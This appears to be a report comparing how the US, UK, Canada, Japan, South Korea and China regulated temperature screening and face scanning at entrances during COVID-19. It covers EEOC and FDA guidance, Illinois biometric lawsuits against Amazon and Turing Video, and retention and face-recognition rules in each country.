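In a new epidemic, the government could reissue the first decree within weeks. It would then have to show that the cameras were necessary, and the CNIL's criteria include whether a system works and whether a less intrusive method would be enough. There is no published evidence on either point from the first decree, and one less intrusive method would be to have an employee count masks with a clicker.

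## United States law on temperature and face scanning at entrances

In the United States, a business may screen anyone who enters unless a particular law forbids it, whereas French courts and regulators expected an operator to point to a legal text before it analysed people's faces or temperatures. No federal privacy law covers all personal data as the GDPR does, and the laws that mattered at entrances each dealt with one part of the check. Disability law bound employers, medical device law bound the companies that made and sold the equipment, and Illinois had its own law on face scans. A warehouse worker in Illinois had some protection from all three, while a shop customer in Ohio had almost none.

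### Temperature checks at work

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits the medical examinations that an employer with 15 or more staff can require. Once someone has started a job, an examination must be "job-related and consistent with business necessity", so that employers cannot look for illnesses unrelated to the work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this rule, counts a temperature reading as a medical examination. In an ordinary flu season, an employer could not have checked all its staff for a fever.

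The agency removed that obstacle on 17 March 2020. The EEOC's *What You Should Know About COVID-19 and the ADA, the Rehabilitation Act* (2020) explains that employers could take temperatures because health authorities had acknowledged that the virus was spreading in the community, and notes that some people with COVID-19 have no fever. The permission depended on the state of the epidemic, not on how well the thermometer worked, so it covered the tablet that showed a normal temperature regardless of what was in front of it. The EEOC was stricter about tests for the virus, which it allowed from April 2020. Employers had to make sure that those tests were accurate and reliable, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *EEOC Issues Technical Assistance on COVID-19 Workplace Issues* (2020).

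An employer could keep out a worker who refused a temperature check. But a worker whose temperature was high for a medical reason, such as hormone treatment, could ask for another kind of screening, and the employer had to treat this like any other request for a disability accommodation.

The ADA also protects temperature records. Employers could log daily results if they kept them confidential, according to *EEOC Issues ADA and Title VII Guidance for Employers on COVID-19* (2020), a summary by the law firm Mintz. They had to keep any medical information in a medical file, separate from the personnel file. This is much harder with a terminal that records attendance and temperature together than with a paper list. One American seller, PopID, described its product as an "audit trail" of employees' faces and names with a temperature for each. If supervisors could open that record to see who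 was late, they could also see who had a fever, and the employer would probably have broken the confidentiality rule.

The EEOC at first assumed that testing everyone at a workplace for the virus always met the business necessity standard. It dropped that assumption in a July 2022 revision, described in the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *EEOC Walks Back Its Advice on When Workplace COVID Testing Is Appropriate*, and required employers to justify such testing from current conditions. The updated guidance also ended the general permission for temperature checks. It allows one only when business necessity justifies it, which generally means that the employer reasonably believes a particular employee has a condition that impairs their work or poses a direct threat. HRMorning's *EEOC updates COVID-19 guidance* advised personnel managers not to take employees' temperatures routinely.

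An employer that still uses a 2020 terminal as a time clock therefore has reason to check whether the terminal still takes every employee's temperature. If it does, the employer is carrying out daily medical examinations, probably without a justification, even if nobody looks at the results.

### Medical devices that sellers said were not medical

A thermal camera used to find overheating motors in a factory is ordinary industrial equipment, but it becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for detecting fevers, according to *FDA lifts requirements for fever screening devices*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The maker of such a camera normally has to notify the FDA before selling it, through a procedure called a 510(k), and wait for clearance.

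In April 2020, the FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Telethermographic Systems* (2020) suspended this requirement for the length of the public health emergency. The agency said it did not intend to object to uncleared cameras if makers followed its recommendations, which included labeling the device as not cleared by the FDA. The policy did not clear any product, and the FDA described it as nonbinding. Buyers could easily mistake these cameras for ones the FDA had reviewed.

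Many sellers avoided the question by denying that their products were medical. IPVM, the surveillance equipment publication, asked 30 American companies that made, relabelled or resold temperature screening devices whether these were medical devices, and 25 said they were not. One reseller called its product "merely a tool to sort out people faster". Another said, "We are a security company, not a medical company." ZKTeco, which made one of the flattened tablets described earlier, said it would do whatever was necessary if the FDA told it otherwise. IPVM's *83% of US Temperature Screening Sellers Falsely Say Not Medical Devices* left out makers with FDA-approved products, so the 83% applies only to the rest of the market. Buyers who called the same sales numbers presumably heard the same answer.

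The sellers were partly right, since a camera that picks people out for a second check does not diagnose anything. But the legal definition of a medical device also covers products meant to prevent disease, which is why buildings put fever cameras in their lobbies. The FDA wrote in *Cantronic Systems Inc* (2021), a warning letter to a Canadian supplier, that a thermal camera meant for measuring body temperature is a medical device even in a non-medical setting.

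The FDA's letter to Cantronic is dated 4 March 2021, the day the agency published its safety communication on thermal cameras. Its press release named four other recipients: Certify Global, Kogniz, Opgal Optronic Industries and Thermavis. Certify's tablet was among those that IPVM had found to flatten high readings. A sixth letter with the same date, the FDA's *Workswell Group s.r.o* (2021), went to a Czech company that had advertised its camera as able to scan an "UNLIMITED number of people" and claimed that a thermal camera could help detect virtually all viral diseases. The FDA gave Cantronic 15 working days to say what it was doing about the violations, but gave Workswell 48 hours because it had sold its camera as a product against COVID-19. The agency could then seize products or seek a court order. In both letters it also warned of the false reassurance that had worried the French health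 council.

The relaxed policy was tied to the public health emergency, which ended on 11 May 2023. The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) then phased out the pandemic exceptions in stages. The last stage for a first group of devices, which appears to include thermal cameras, began on 7 November 2023, according to the Cargo Systems Messaging Service's notice to importers, *FDA Transition for Medical Devices Marketed Under EUA or an Enforcement Policy* (2023). From then on, makers could keep selling only if they had applied for ordinary clearance. For clinical electronic thermometers, the FDA concluded from its experience that it should keep some of the relaxed rules, even before the 2025 exemption. A company that wants to sell a new fever camera for entrances in 2026 must follow the rules that applied in 2019.

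The device law gave little protection to the people being measured. The FDA enforces it against makers and sellers, not the businesses that install the cameras, and a visitor turned away because of an uncleared device cannot sue under it. Clearance did matter to workers in Illinois, however, in lawsuits over a different issue.

### Face scans and the Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye and of "hand or face geometry". Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and get consent before passing them on. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but only officials can enforce them. In Illinois, a person whose face was scanned can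 sue without having suffered any further harm, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to the National Law Review.

The Illinois law does not cover temperature checks with a handheld thermometer, because a temperature is not a biometric identifier. It is less clear whether the law covers tablets that have to find a face before they can measure the forehead. Brooks Olds, who worked for the window maker Pella in Illinois, sued the company, saying that its daily check scanned the geometry of his face to aim the device. According to Shaak, in *Class Action Claims Pella's Face-Scanning Temperature Checks Violated Ill. Workers' Privacy Rights*, Olds also said that the device built a template from repeated scans and used it to identify him and track his temperature. Only the template clearly resembles what legislators had in mind in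 2008. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California held, in a case against Meta, that the Illinois law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone. On that reading, a mask detector that only sorts faces into masked and unmasked would be lawful without a release.

The fullest ruling on a screening kiosk is *Trio v. Turing Video, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Sandra Trio decorated cakes at a Jewel-Osco supermarket in Algonquin, and had to use a kiosk called the Turing Shield before each shift. By her account, it worked like this:

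1. She filled in a health questionnaire on her phone, which then showed a QR code.
2. The kiosk scanned the code, and its camera captured her face and recognised her.
3. The software found her forehead, a thermal sensor measured it, and the camera checked for a mask.
4. The kiosk printed a badge that said whether she had passed.
5. Her face scan, temperature, answers and mask result went to a database with room for 20 million faces, on servers that belonged partly to Amazon Web Services.

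Trio had signed no release. Turing, a California company, asked the court to dismiss the case. It said it had sold the kiosks to the supermarket's parent company outside Illinois, but its purchase orders showed at least 30 customers in the state, one of whom seems to have ordered 106 kiosks for nearly $366,000. Turing also argued that the law covers only a detailed map of a face. Judge John Robert Blakey replied that this definition came from a description of another company's software, not the statute, and found that Trio had plausibly alleged a scan of face geometry.

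Turing's most serious defence was the federal Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act. It protects people who supply or administer "covered countermeasures" in a declared health emergency from almost all lawsuits over losses connected with them. Congress wanted vaccine makers and others to act quickly without fear of being sued. To count as a countermeasure, a device generally needs clearance or emergency authorisation from the FDA, and the Turing Shield had neither. The company argued that the relaxed policy of April 2020 gave it clearance in effect. The judge rejected this because the FDA had only promised not to object. On 26 September 2022 he refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether Trio's account was true.

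Amazon raised the same defence and won. Workers had sued the company in autumn 2020 over face scans during daily checks at its Illinois warehouses. The first complaint came from a yard marshal in Mundelein, according to *Amazon Coronavirus Temperature Checks Violate Illinois Biometric Privacy Law, Class Action Claims*. In January 2022 Judge Mary Rowland let another former worker, William Naughton, proceed with his claims without ruling on their merits, as the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Amazon loses bid to dismiss BIPA suit* (2022) reported. Naughton alleged that Amazon stored his face data in a database when it could have discarded the data after each check, according to Biometric Update's *Motion to dismiss biometric data privacy suit over Amazon health screening rejected*. By 2024 the named plaintiff was Cynthia Redd, who had worked at a Monee warehouse where thermal cameras stood near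 the entrance from about spring 2020 to August 2021.

On 4 June 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *Redd v. Amazon.com, Inc*, gave judgment for the company. Redd accepted that Amazon and its cameras came under the PREP Act, so the argument was about two other points:

- Redd said the Act protects against claims for injury, illness and damage to property, and that losing control of one's face data is none of these. The health department's own lawyers had read the Act that way in 2020. The judge, Sunil Harjani, replied that the Act covers "any type of loss", that its list only gives examples, and that the department's opinion was not binding and contained no reasoning.
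- Redd also said that the cameras had not harmed her and that the harm came from Amazon's failure to ask. Harjani held that the two could not be separated, because without the cameras there would have been nothing to consent to.

The second answer is weaker. Amazon could have used the same cameras and asked workers to sign a form, so the pandemic measure did not require the omission Redd complained about. However, courts in several states had already applied the Act to claims over vaccines given without consent, and it would be odd if a missing signature defeated the immunity for a thermometer but not for an injection. Harjani distinguished a Californian case in which workers had to arrive 15 minutes early for screening without pay. Their loss came from the unpaid time, regardless of how the employer used it, and the judge in that case had found no causal link to the screening.

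The court did not decide whether the cameras scanned anyone's face geometry, which Amazon disputed. A future plaintiff could still argue that the camera was not a covered countermeasure, a point Redd did not contest.

| Suit | Equipment | What the worker alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redd v. Amazon | Thermal cameras at a warehouse | Face scans without notice or consent, no public retention schedule, data passed to others | Judgment for Amazon under the PREP Act, June 2024 |
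| Trio v. Turing Video | Kiosk at a supermarket | Face scans without a release, passed to a cloud host | Court refused to dismiss, September 2022; final outcome unclear |
| Olds v. Pella | Temperature scanner at a workplace | Face template built without a release | Moved to federal court, July 2021; final outcome unclear |
| Trio v. Amazon Web Services | Cloud storage for the Turing kiosks | Host kept the face data and used them to improve its own face software | Filed January 2023; final outcome unclear |

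*Amazon Web Services Hit with Class Action* reports that, in the last of these suits, Trio alleged that her face had helped to improve Rekognition, an image-recognition product that Amazon sells to businesses and police forces. If this is true, a supermarket check lasting a few seconds also supplied training material for a commercial product.

Potential damages have since fallen. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law again with every scan. A worker who passed a face scanner on 200 shifts could then seek $200,000 for negligent collection, and a workforce of 1,000 could seek $200 million. In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count once, reducing those figures to $1,000 and $1 million. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that the change also applies to cases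 already pending, as Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports. The ruling was unanimous, according to Privacy World's *Seventh Circuit Holds Amendment Decreasing BIPA Exposure Applies Retroactively* (2026). The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over Illinois law and could still disagree.

The lower figure seems closer to the harm done by an unsigned form. It also means a single worker's claim is rarely worth a lawyer's time unless many workers sue together.

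### Customers and visitors

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover temperatures taken by a supermarket or stadium, though people often assumed it did. The law binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their bills, and contractors who handle data for them. It protects a temperature that a nurse writes in a patient's chart, but not the same reading logged by a stadium guard beside a season-ticket number. It also excludes the records a hospital keeps about its own staff as their employer.

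California came closest to filling the gap. Its Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, required businesses to tell people what data they were collecting and why, at or before collection. It applied to companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue and to some smaller ones that dealt heavily in data. A sign at the entrance could satisfy this requirement. Customers could also ask to see or delete the data a business held on them, but the business did not need their consent to collect it, and they could sue only over certain data breaches. Since 2023, businesses have also had to say how long they keep each kind of data, or how they decide.

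Elsewhere, the main federal safeguard was the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A shop that kept face images after promising to store nothing faced a much greater risk of enforcement than one that had made no promise. The commission has also acted when a system harmed shoppers. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after the chain's cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

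Members of Congress proposed two broader privacy bills in May 2020, but neither passed. Republican senators led by Roger Wicker introduced the COVID-19 Consumer Data Protection Act, which would have required companies to get consent before using health or location data to track the virus. It excluded data used only to decide whether an employee or visitor could enter a site, so it would not have covered nearly all temperature checks at the door. The Democrats' stricter Public Health Emergency Privacy Act would have banned using emergency health data for advertising, required the data to be deleted after the emergency and let individuals sue.

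The Constitution adds little protection for customers of private businesses, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds only the government. The nearest precedent for screening at a courthouse, public school or city bus station is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, because the device was not in general public use and revealed details of the inside of a home.

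*Kyllo* involved a thermal imager aimed at a home, whereas a person entering a courthouse is in public, with their face visible to everyone. A lawyer could still argue that measuring their temperature is a search because temperature is not visible to the eye. That argument weakened as thousands of lobbies installed the same cameras, since the *Kyllo* ruling depended partly on the device being uncommon. Even if a reading is a search, the Supreme Court has allowed brief checks of everyone without suspicion for purposes such as road safety, though it struck down a checkpoint aimed mainly at catching drug offenders. A short fever check to protect public health would probably be lawful. The legal justification would be much weaker if the building passed the readings or face images to the police.

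### What the ACLU and the businesses wanted

Jay Stanley, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) analyst who covered the subject, argued in May 2020 that temperature checks should be introduced only if public health experts judged them worthwhile. He was particularly doubtful about cameras that measure people from a distance. The ACLU's Illinois branch had campaigned for the 2008 biometric law used in the lawsuits over face scans.

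Businesses had reasonable grounds for screening in the spring of 2020. They had to keep warehouses and food shops running, the EEOC had told them they could take temperatures, and Amazon argued in court that cameras in its busiest buildings reduced the risk of infection. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked Congress to protect businesses from lawsuits by people who caught the virus on their premises. An employer that expected such suits had a reason to screen even if it doubted the thermometer's accuracy, because it could easily show a jury that it had checked people at the door.

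These arguments justify measuring people's temperatures more than they justify storing scans of their faces. Employers could have given written notice and collected a signature once, by phone, before the first shift, so these steps would not have slowed the response much. *Amazon Sued for BIPA Violations* (2020), an October post on the law blog Workplace Privacy Report, advised organisations to ask whether a screening product would work and whether they could run it lawfully. Having a guard use a handheld thermometer avoids most of the legal problems, because it involves no face scan and the readings don't have to be recorded. But it is slow. If 1,000 people arrive for a shift within half an hour and each reading takes ten seconds, the warehouse needs six guards at the door.

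## Rules in the United Kingdom, Canada and Asia

During the pandemic, businesses in Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and China could take temperatures at the door, and some were required to. The rules differed more on whether a business could keep a record, how long it could keep one, and whether the device could also recognise the visitor's face. Many of these rules were official advice, so they are better evidence of what regulators wanted than of what happened in practice.

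### Permission to screen

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), let employers use thermal cameras if they could justify them. It published its guidance in May 2020, when Britain still applied the GDPR, according to *COVID-19 Coronavirus Business Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Dechert. The ICO told employers to monitor staff only in ways that were necessary, proportionate and in line with what staff could reasonably expect. A camera might fail that test if a less intrusive measure achieved the same result, according to SCL's *ICO guidance for employers on COVID-19 workplace testing*. As a less intrusive measure, Dechert suggested asking staff to take their own temperature every day and stay at home if it was high.

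Unlike the Belgian airports, British employers had a national law they could rely on. Article 9 of the GDPR lets a country's law permit employers to process health data that they need to meet their duties under employment law, and Parliament had passed such a provision in 2018. According to RPC's *COVID-19 testing and monitoring in the workplace* (2020), the ICO pointed employers to this provision and to the ordinary ground of legitimate interests. The provision covers only employment, so a shop could not rely on it to log its customers' temperatures.

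On 3 July 2020, just before pubs and restaurants reopened in England, the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warned that thermal cameras were not a reliable way to detect the virus. In *Don't rely on temperature screening products for detection of coronavirus (COVID-19)*, the MHRA told businesses not to screen people with cameras made for other purposes, such as site security. It also threatened enforcement action against sellers who claimed that their cameras could diagnose COVID-19.

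A year later the MHRA was more lenient with users. Its *Guidance on equipment for temperature screening* (2021) said the agency was not considering restricting businesses, which could use non-medical cameras at their own risk. The agency remained strict with sellers. They could not avoid the rules by claiming, as many American sellers did, that a camera advertised for detecting fevers was not a medical device.

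The MHRA advised buyers to look for a stated accuracy of ±0.5 °C for thermal cameras and ±0.3 °C for thermometers. But the FDA had found in a trial of handheld thermometers that makers' stated accuracy was a poor guide to readings on people, so a British shop could follow the advice and still buy a thermometer that missed most fevers. An employer following both regulators would also have had trouble justifying a camera, because the ICO wanted evidence that one was needed and the MHRA saw little scientific evidence that the cameras worked.

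Canada made temperature screening compulsory for air travel even though its chief public health officer, Theresa Tam, had called temperature-taking "not effective at all" for COVID-19 screening. British Columbia's health officer, Bonnie Henry, called it "not particularly helpful", according to BIV's *B.C. authorities might be cool to workplace temperature screenings* (2020). Air Canada and WestJet began checking passengers in May 2020. From 9 July, airlines had to check everyone flying to Canada before departure. Government screeners began checking departing passengers at the four busiest Canadian airports on 30 July and at another 11 on 23 September, according to the Government of Canada's *Temperature Screening for Air Travel* (2020). They also checked airport staff who entered the restricted area.

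A passenger with a high reading could show a medical certificate that explained it. Anyone without a certificate rested for ten minutes in a separate area before a second reading. If the second reading was also high, the passenger could not go through security and had to rebook after 14 days.

The rest period gave skin warmed by hot air time to cool. A passenger whose fever came from something other than COVID-19, such as a kidney infection, still could not fly for two weeks unless a doctor had already certified the cause. Unlike the airport checks of 2003, the procedure published in 2020 did not include an examination by a nurse.

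Canadian employers received mixed advice. A BIV article warned that they could not automatically justify using thermometers and thermal cameras at work just because fever was a common symptom. The law firm Gowling WLG wrote in *Temperature screening at workplaces* that a check might be reasonable because it was quick and non-invasive. Legal protection for a worker's data depended on the job and the province. The federal privacy law for businesses covers employees only in federally regulated industries such as airlines and banks. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own laws for private employers, but a factory worker in Ontario had no general privacy statute covering them.

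Canada's privacy commissioners said that privacy laws still applied but did not prevent an effective response to COVID-19, according to Mondaq's *Privacy commissioners privacy laws not a barrier to effective COVID-19 response*. JD Supra's *Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner weighs in on data processing* lists the federal commissioner's examples of when an organisation could collect data without consent, such as a critical illness or a disclosure required by law. A shop that chose to take temperatures fits neither example, so it presumably needed consent, though a person who read a sign and then stood still for the thermometer might have given it.

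Japan's economy and communications ministries said in a question-and-answer paper of March 2021 that a shop, office or hotel with authority over its premises could turn a visitor away because of a thermal camera reading. They recommended a second reading with a thermometer because the cameras might be inaccurate, and warned that a camera could read too high in summer. Because a public display of the result could cause disputes, they suggested turning off spoken announcements and showing the result only to the visitor and the manager, unlike the wall screen in Lisses.

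The ministries also decided that the reading was not sensitive data. Japanese law generally requires consent before a business collects sensitive data, which include health readings that medical staff take during a check-up or treatment. Shop staff are not medical staff, so a shop did not need visitors' consent, though it had to tell them about the camera. The judge in the Lisses case looked instead at why the town was measuring people, and by that test the same reading is health data.

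In South Korea and China, temperature checks were routine at offices and public buildings from early 2020, and regulators focused mainly on the data.

### Records and how long they lasted

If an operator only wanted to find people above a temperature limit, the Japanese ministries expected it to delete the images at once. If the equipment could not do this automatically, the operator was to restrict access to the images and delete them as soon as possible. The ministries' model notice for a building manager gives the limit (37.5 °C), the number of cameras at each entrance, the name of the contractor and the start and end dates of screening.

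The end date is the most useful part because the owner must then decide again whether to continue. But the paper was only advice, and the privacy commission did not issue its alert on thermal cameras until 2023, when many owners were already getting rid of the equipment.

Lawsuits over ordinary security cameras give a rough idea of how long Japanese courts let owners keep images. In the cases that the Personal Information Protection Commission collected for its March 2023 guidance on face recognition cameras, owners had kept footage for between 90 hours and 45 days. One court accepted a convenience store keeping it for a month. Keeping images from a temperature check that long is much harder to justify, because the check is over once the visitor has passed, while a shop may need its footage if it discovers a theft later.

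The ICO set no fixed retention period in Britain. It told employers to collect and keep only the minimum data they needed, according to Personnel Today's *ICO guidance on workplace coronavirus testing published*, and to tell staff how long they would keep it, according to Doyle Clayton's *ICO issues new guidance on COVID-19 workplace testing*. Even if nobody had logged the temperature reading, an employer who sent someone home had to record the reason for the absence, as Personnel Today's *Could temperature checks turn up the heat on the return to work* explains. The result of a temperature check could then end up in a personnel file, where data protection law applied.

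The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), which ran the checks inside Canadian airports, published a privacy evaluation in March 2021, seven months after screening began. According to its *Privacy Compliance Evaluation Summary* (2021), CATSA relied on the transport minister's emergency orders as its legal basis, treated the data as having only limited sensitivity, and found no major concerns. The summary contains no retention period and no information on whether screeners recorded the readings. CATSA sent the federal Privacy Commissioner a copy in February 2021. Under the GDPR, it would have had to finish any required assessment before screening began.

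South Korea had the clearest rule on recording. On 5 November 2020, its Personal Information Protection Commission barred operators from storing footage from thermal cameras that film or recognise faces, according to Kim's *Thermal Cameras for COVID-19 Prevention Do Not Store Facial Images*. The commission had found that some models were storing video of people's faces.

In May 2021 the newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a test of a popular Chinese-made scanner in *Thermal imaging cameras may be transmitting images of your face overseas*. An IT firm had run the scanner for about six weeks and found it exchanging up to 400 megabytes of data a day with servers in China and the United States. The firm's staff could also watch and listen through the device using a phone app. After filtering out noise, they could hear conversations up to 30 metres away.

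The firm's analysis has weaknesses. The firm stayed anonymous, and its report reached the newspaper through a civic group that campaigned against the misuse of thermal cameras. The traffic was encrypted, so the firm inferred from the volume of data that the scanner was sending pictures. Jo's report on the science ministry's own check that August mentions no device that had sent faces abroad.

The commission planned to inspect the operators too, in large public institutions and private companies, by the end of 2021. In April 2022 it fined two businesses for storing thermal camera images without consent and two others for failing to explain why they had refused people access to their own data, according to PIPC's *The 6th plenary session of 2022* (2022). The four fines totalled 12 million won, an average of 3 million won each, which was about the price of two of the scanners that Hankyoreh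 described. Fines of that size are unlikely to have worried a large employer.

South Korean health officials also used stored footage to trace infections. They could require a shop that a patient's close contact had visited to hand over camera footage and card receipts without asking its customers. Under the government's October 2021 rules on personal data in emergencies, whoever held data collected for epidemic control had to destroy them once they were no longer needed. Reuse for another purpose required a specific law or separate consent. The ban on storing face video from thermal cameras probably did little to hinder tracing, since many shops already had ordinary security cameras.

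China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued a similar rule in February 2020. It told organisations to collect only the data they needed to control the epidemic and not to use them for anything else.

### Adding face recognition

The Japanese ministries told operators to count masks without identifying anyone where that was enough, and otherwise to explain publicly why they needed face templates. For temperature checks, they saw no need for face data where a member of staff stood close enough to speak to a visitor with a high reading. They told owners who added a thermal sensor to a terminal that already controlled entry or analysed customers to keep the two sets of data clearly separate. In their March 2022 guidebook on commercial cameras, the ministries also urged great caution over software that infers someone's health from an image.

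The Japanese commission's 2023 guidance covers a different use, in which a station or airport compares everyone who passes with a list to prevent crime or find missing people. Japanese law does not generally require consent for this, so the commission relied on other safeguards. Operators must announce that they use face recognition, and should limit the list to people who are very likely to offend and set a date for deleting each entry. A commission official told a JIPDEC seminar that many of the companies the official had interviewed listed a person only if the camera had clearly recorded the offence.

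The guidance does not cover offices where employees have agreed to enter by facial recognition. It would probably apply to a chain of shops that reused its fever-screening terminals to look for shoplifters, because the commission included cameras that owners installed for commercial purposes and later converted.

In Britain, the ICO's decisions on face recognition have been stricter than its advice on temperature checks. In June 2021 the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported that none of the organisations in the ICO's completed investigations of live face recognition in public places had fully justified its use. In February 2024 the ICO ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Staff had no clear way to opt out, and the ICO thought that cards or fobs would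 have been enough. A temperature terminal from 2020 that now serves only as a time clock uses face recognition for the same purpose, although the Serco case did not involve temperature screening.

Cameras hidden in the information screens of 12 Cadillac Fairview malls in Canada estimated the age and gender of passers-by from their faces. The company said it had kept no images. In October 2020 the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners reported that a supplier had stored about five million numerical representations of faces, and that stickers on the doors were not enough to obtain valid consent. A shop with a temperature tablet ran the same risk if it relied on its supplier's assurance that the device stored nothing.

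South Korean law treats a face template as sensitive data, so an employer needs separate consent or a specific law to process it. In January 2023 the National Human Rights Commission asked the prime minister to keep public institutions from adopting remote face recognition until a law contained safeguards. The prime minister had accepted the recommendation by February 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission*. The recommendation would have held back projects like Bucheon's plan to trace infected people through street cameras.

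China went furthest in combining temperature checks with identification. In March 2020 the Beijing company Hanwang told Reuters that its software could recognise people in masks and, when connected to a temperature sensor, name anyone with a reading above 38 °C. Housing compounds and offices installed gates that checked both temperature and identity. Some residents objected, including Lao Dongyan, a law professor whose Beijing compound planned to install face recognition gates that year. After she protested, the managers agreed to let residents use a card or a phone instead.

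The Supreme People's Court turned that compromise into a rule in August 2021. The rule lets residents ask a court for another way in if their building manager allows entry only by facial recognition. But an organisation is not liable for processing faces if this was necessary to respond to a public health emergency. Operators of temperature-screening gates could have relied on that exception while the emergency lasted, so the rule probably protected residents more after China dropped its strict controls in the winter of 2022–23 than before.

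China's national measures on face recognition have applied since 1 June 2025. An organisation needs a specific purpose and a real need, and must assess the risks beforehand. It may not make face recognition the only way to verify people if another method would achieve the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. The face data must stay on the device unless the person separately consents to sending them elsewhere or a law provides for it, and they may generally be kept only as long as necessary. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

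As written, these measures would prohibit many of the entrance gates used in 2020. They also affect terminal suppliers, because a system that sends every face to the cloud breaks the storage rule unless each person has agreed. But they give the state wide latitude, since they allow face recognition cameras in public places where public security requires them. They do not cover mask detection that identifies nobody, or temperature readings, which remain subject to China's general privacy law of 2021.

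| Country | May a venue screen? | May it record? | For how long? | May it add face recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the employer can justify it (2020) | Only the minimum it needs (2020) | No fixed period, but staff should know it (2020) | Only if necessary, and staff need a real alternative (2024) |
| Canada | Yes, and compulsory for air travel (from July 2020) | No specific rule in CATSA's summary (2021) | No period in CATSA's summary (2021) | Only with valid consent (2020) |
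| Japan | Yes, with notice and preferably a second reading (2021) | Images only if the device cannot delete them at once (2021) | As short a time as possible (2021) | Not if the check works without it (2021); for crime prevention, with notice and a restricted list (2023) |
| South Korea | Yes (2020) | No face video (November 2020) | Until no longer needed for epidemic control (2021) | With separate consent or a specific law (2021); public institutions to wait for a law on remote use (2024) |
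| China | Yes, and often compulsory (2020) | Yes, for epidemic control only (2020) | Faces, no longer than necessary (June 2025) | Yes, but not as the only way in (2021 for housing, 2025 generally) |
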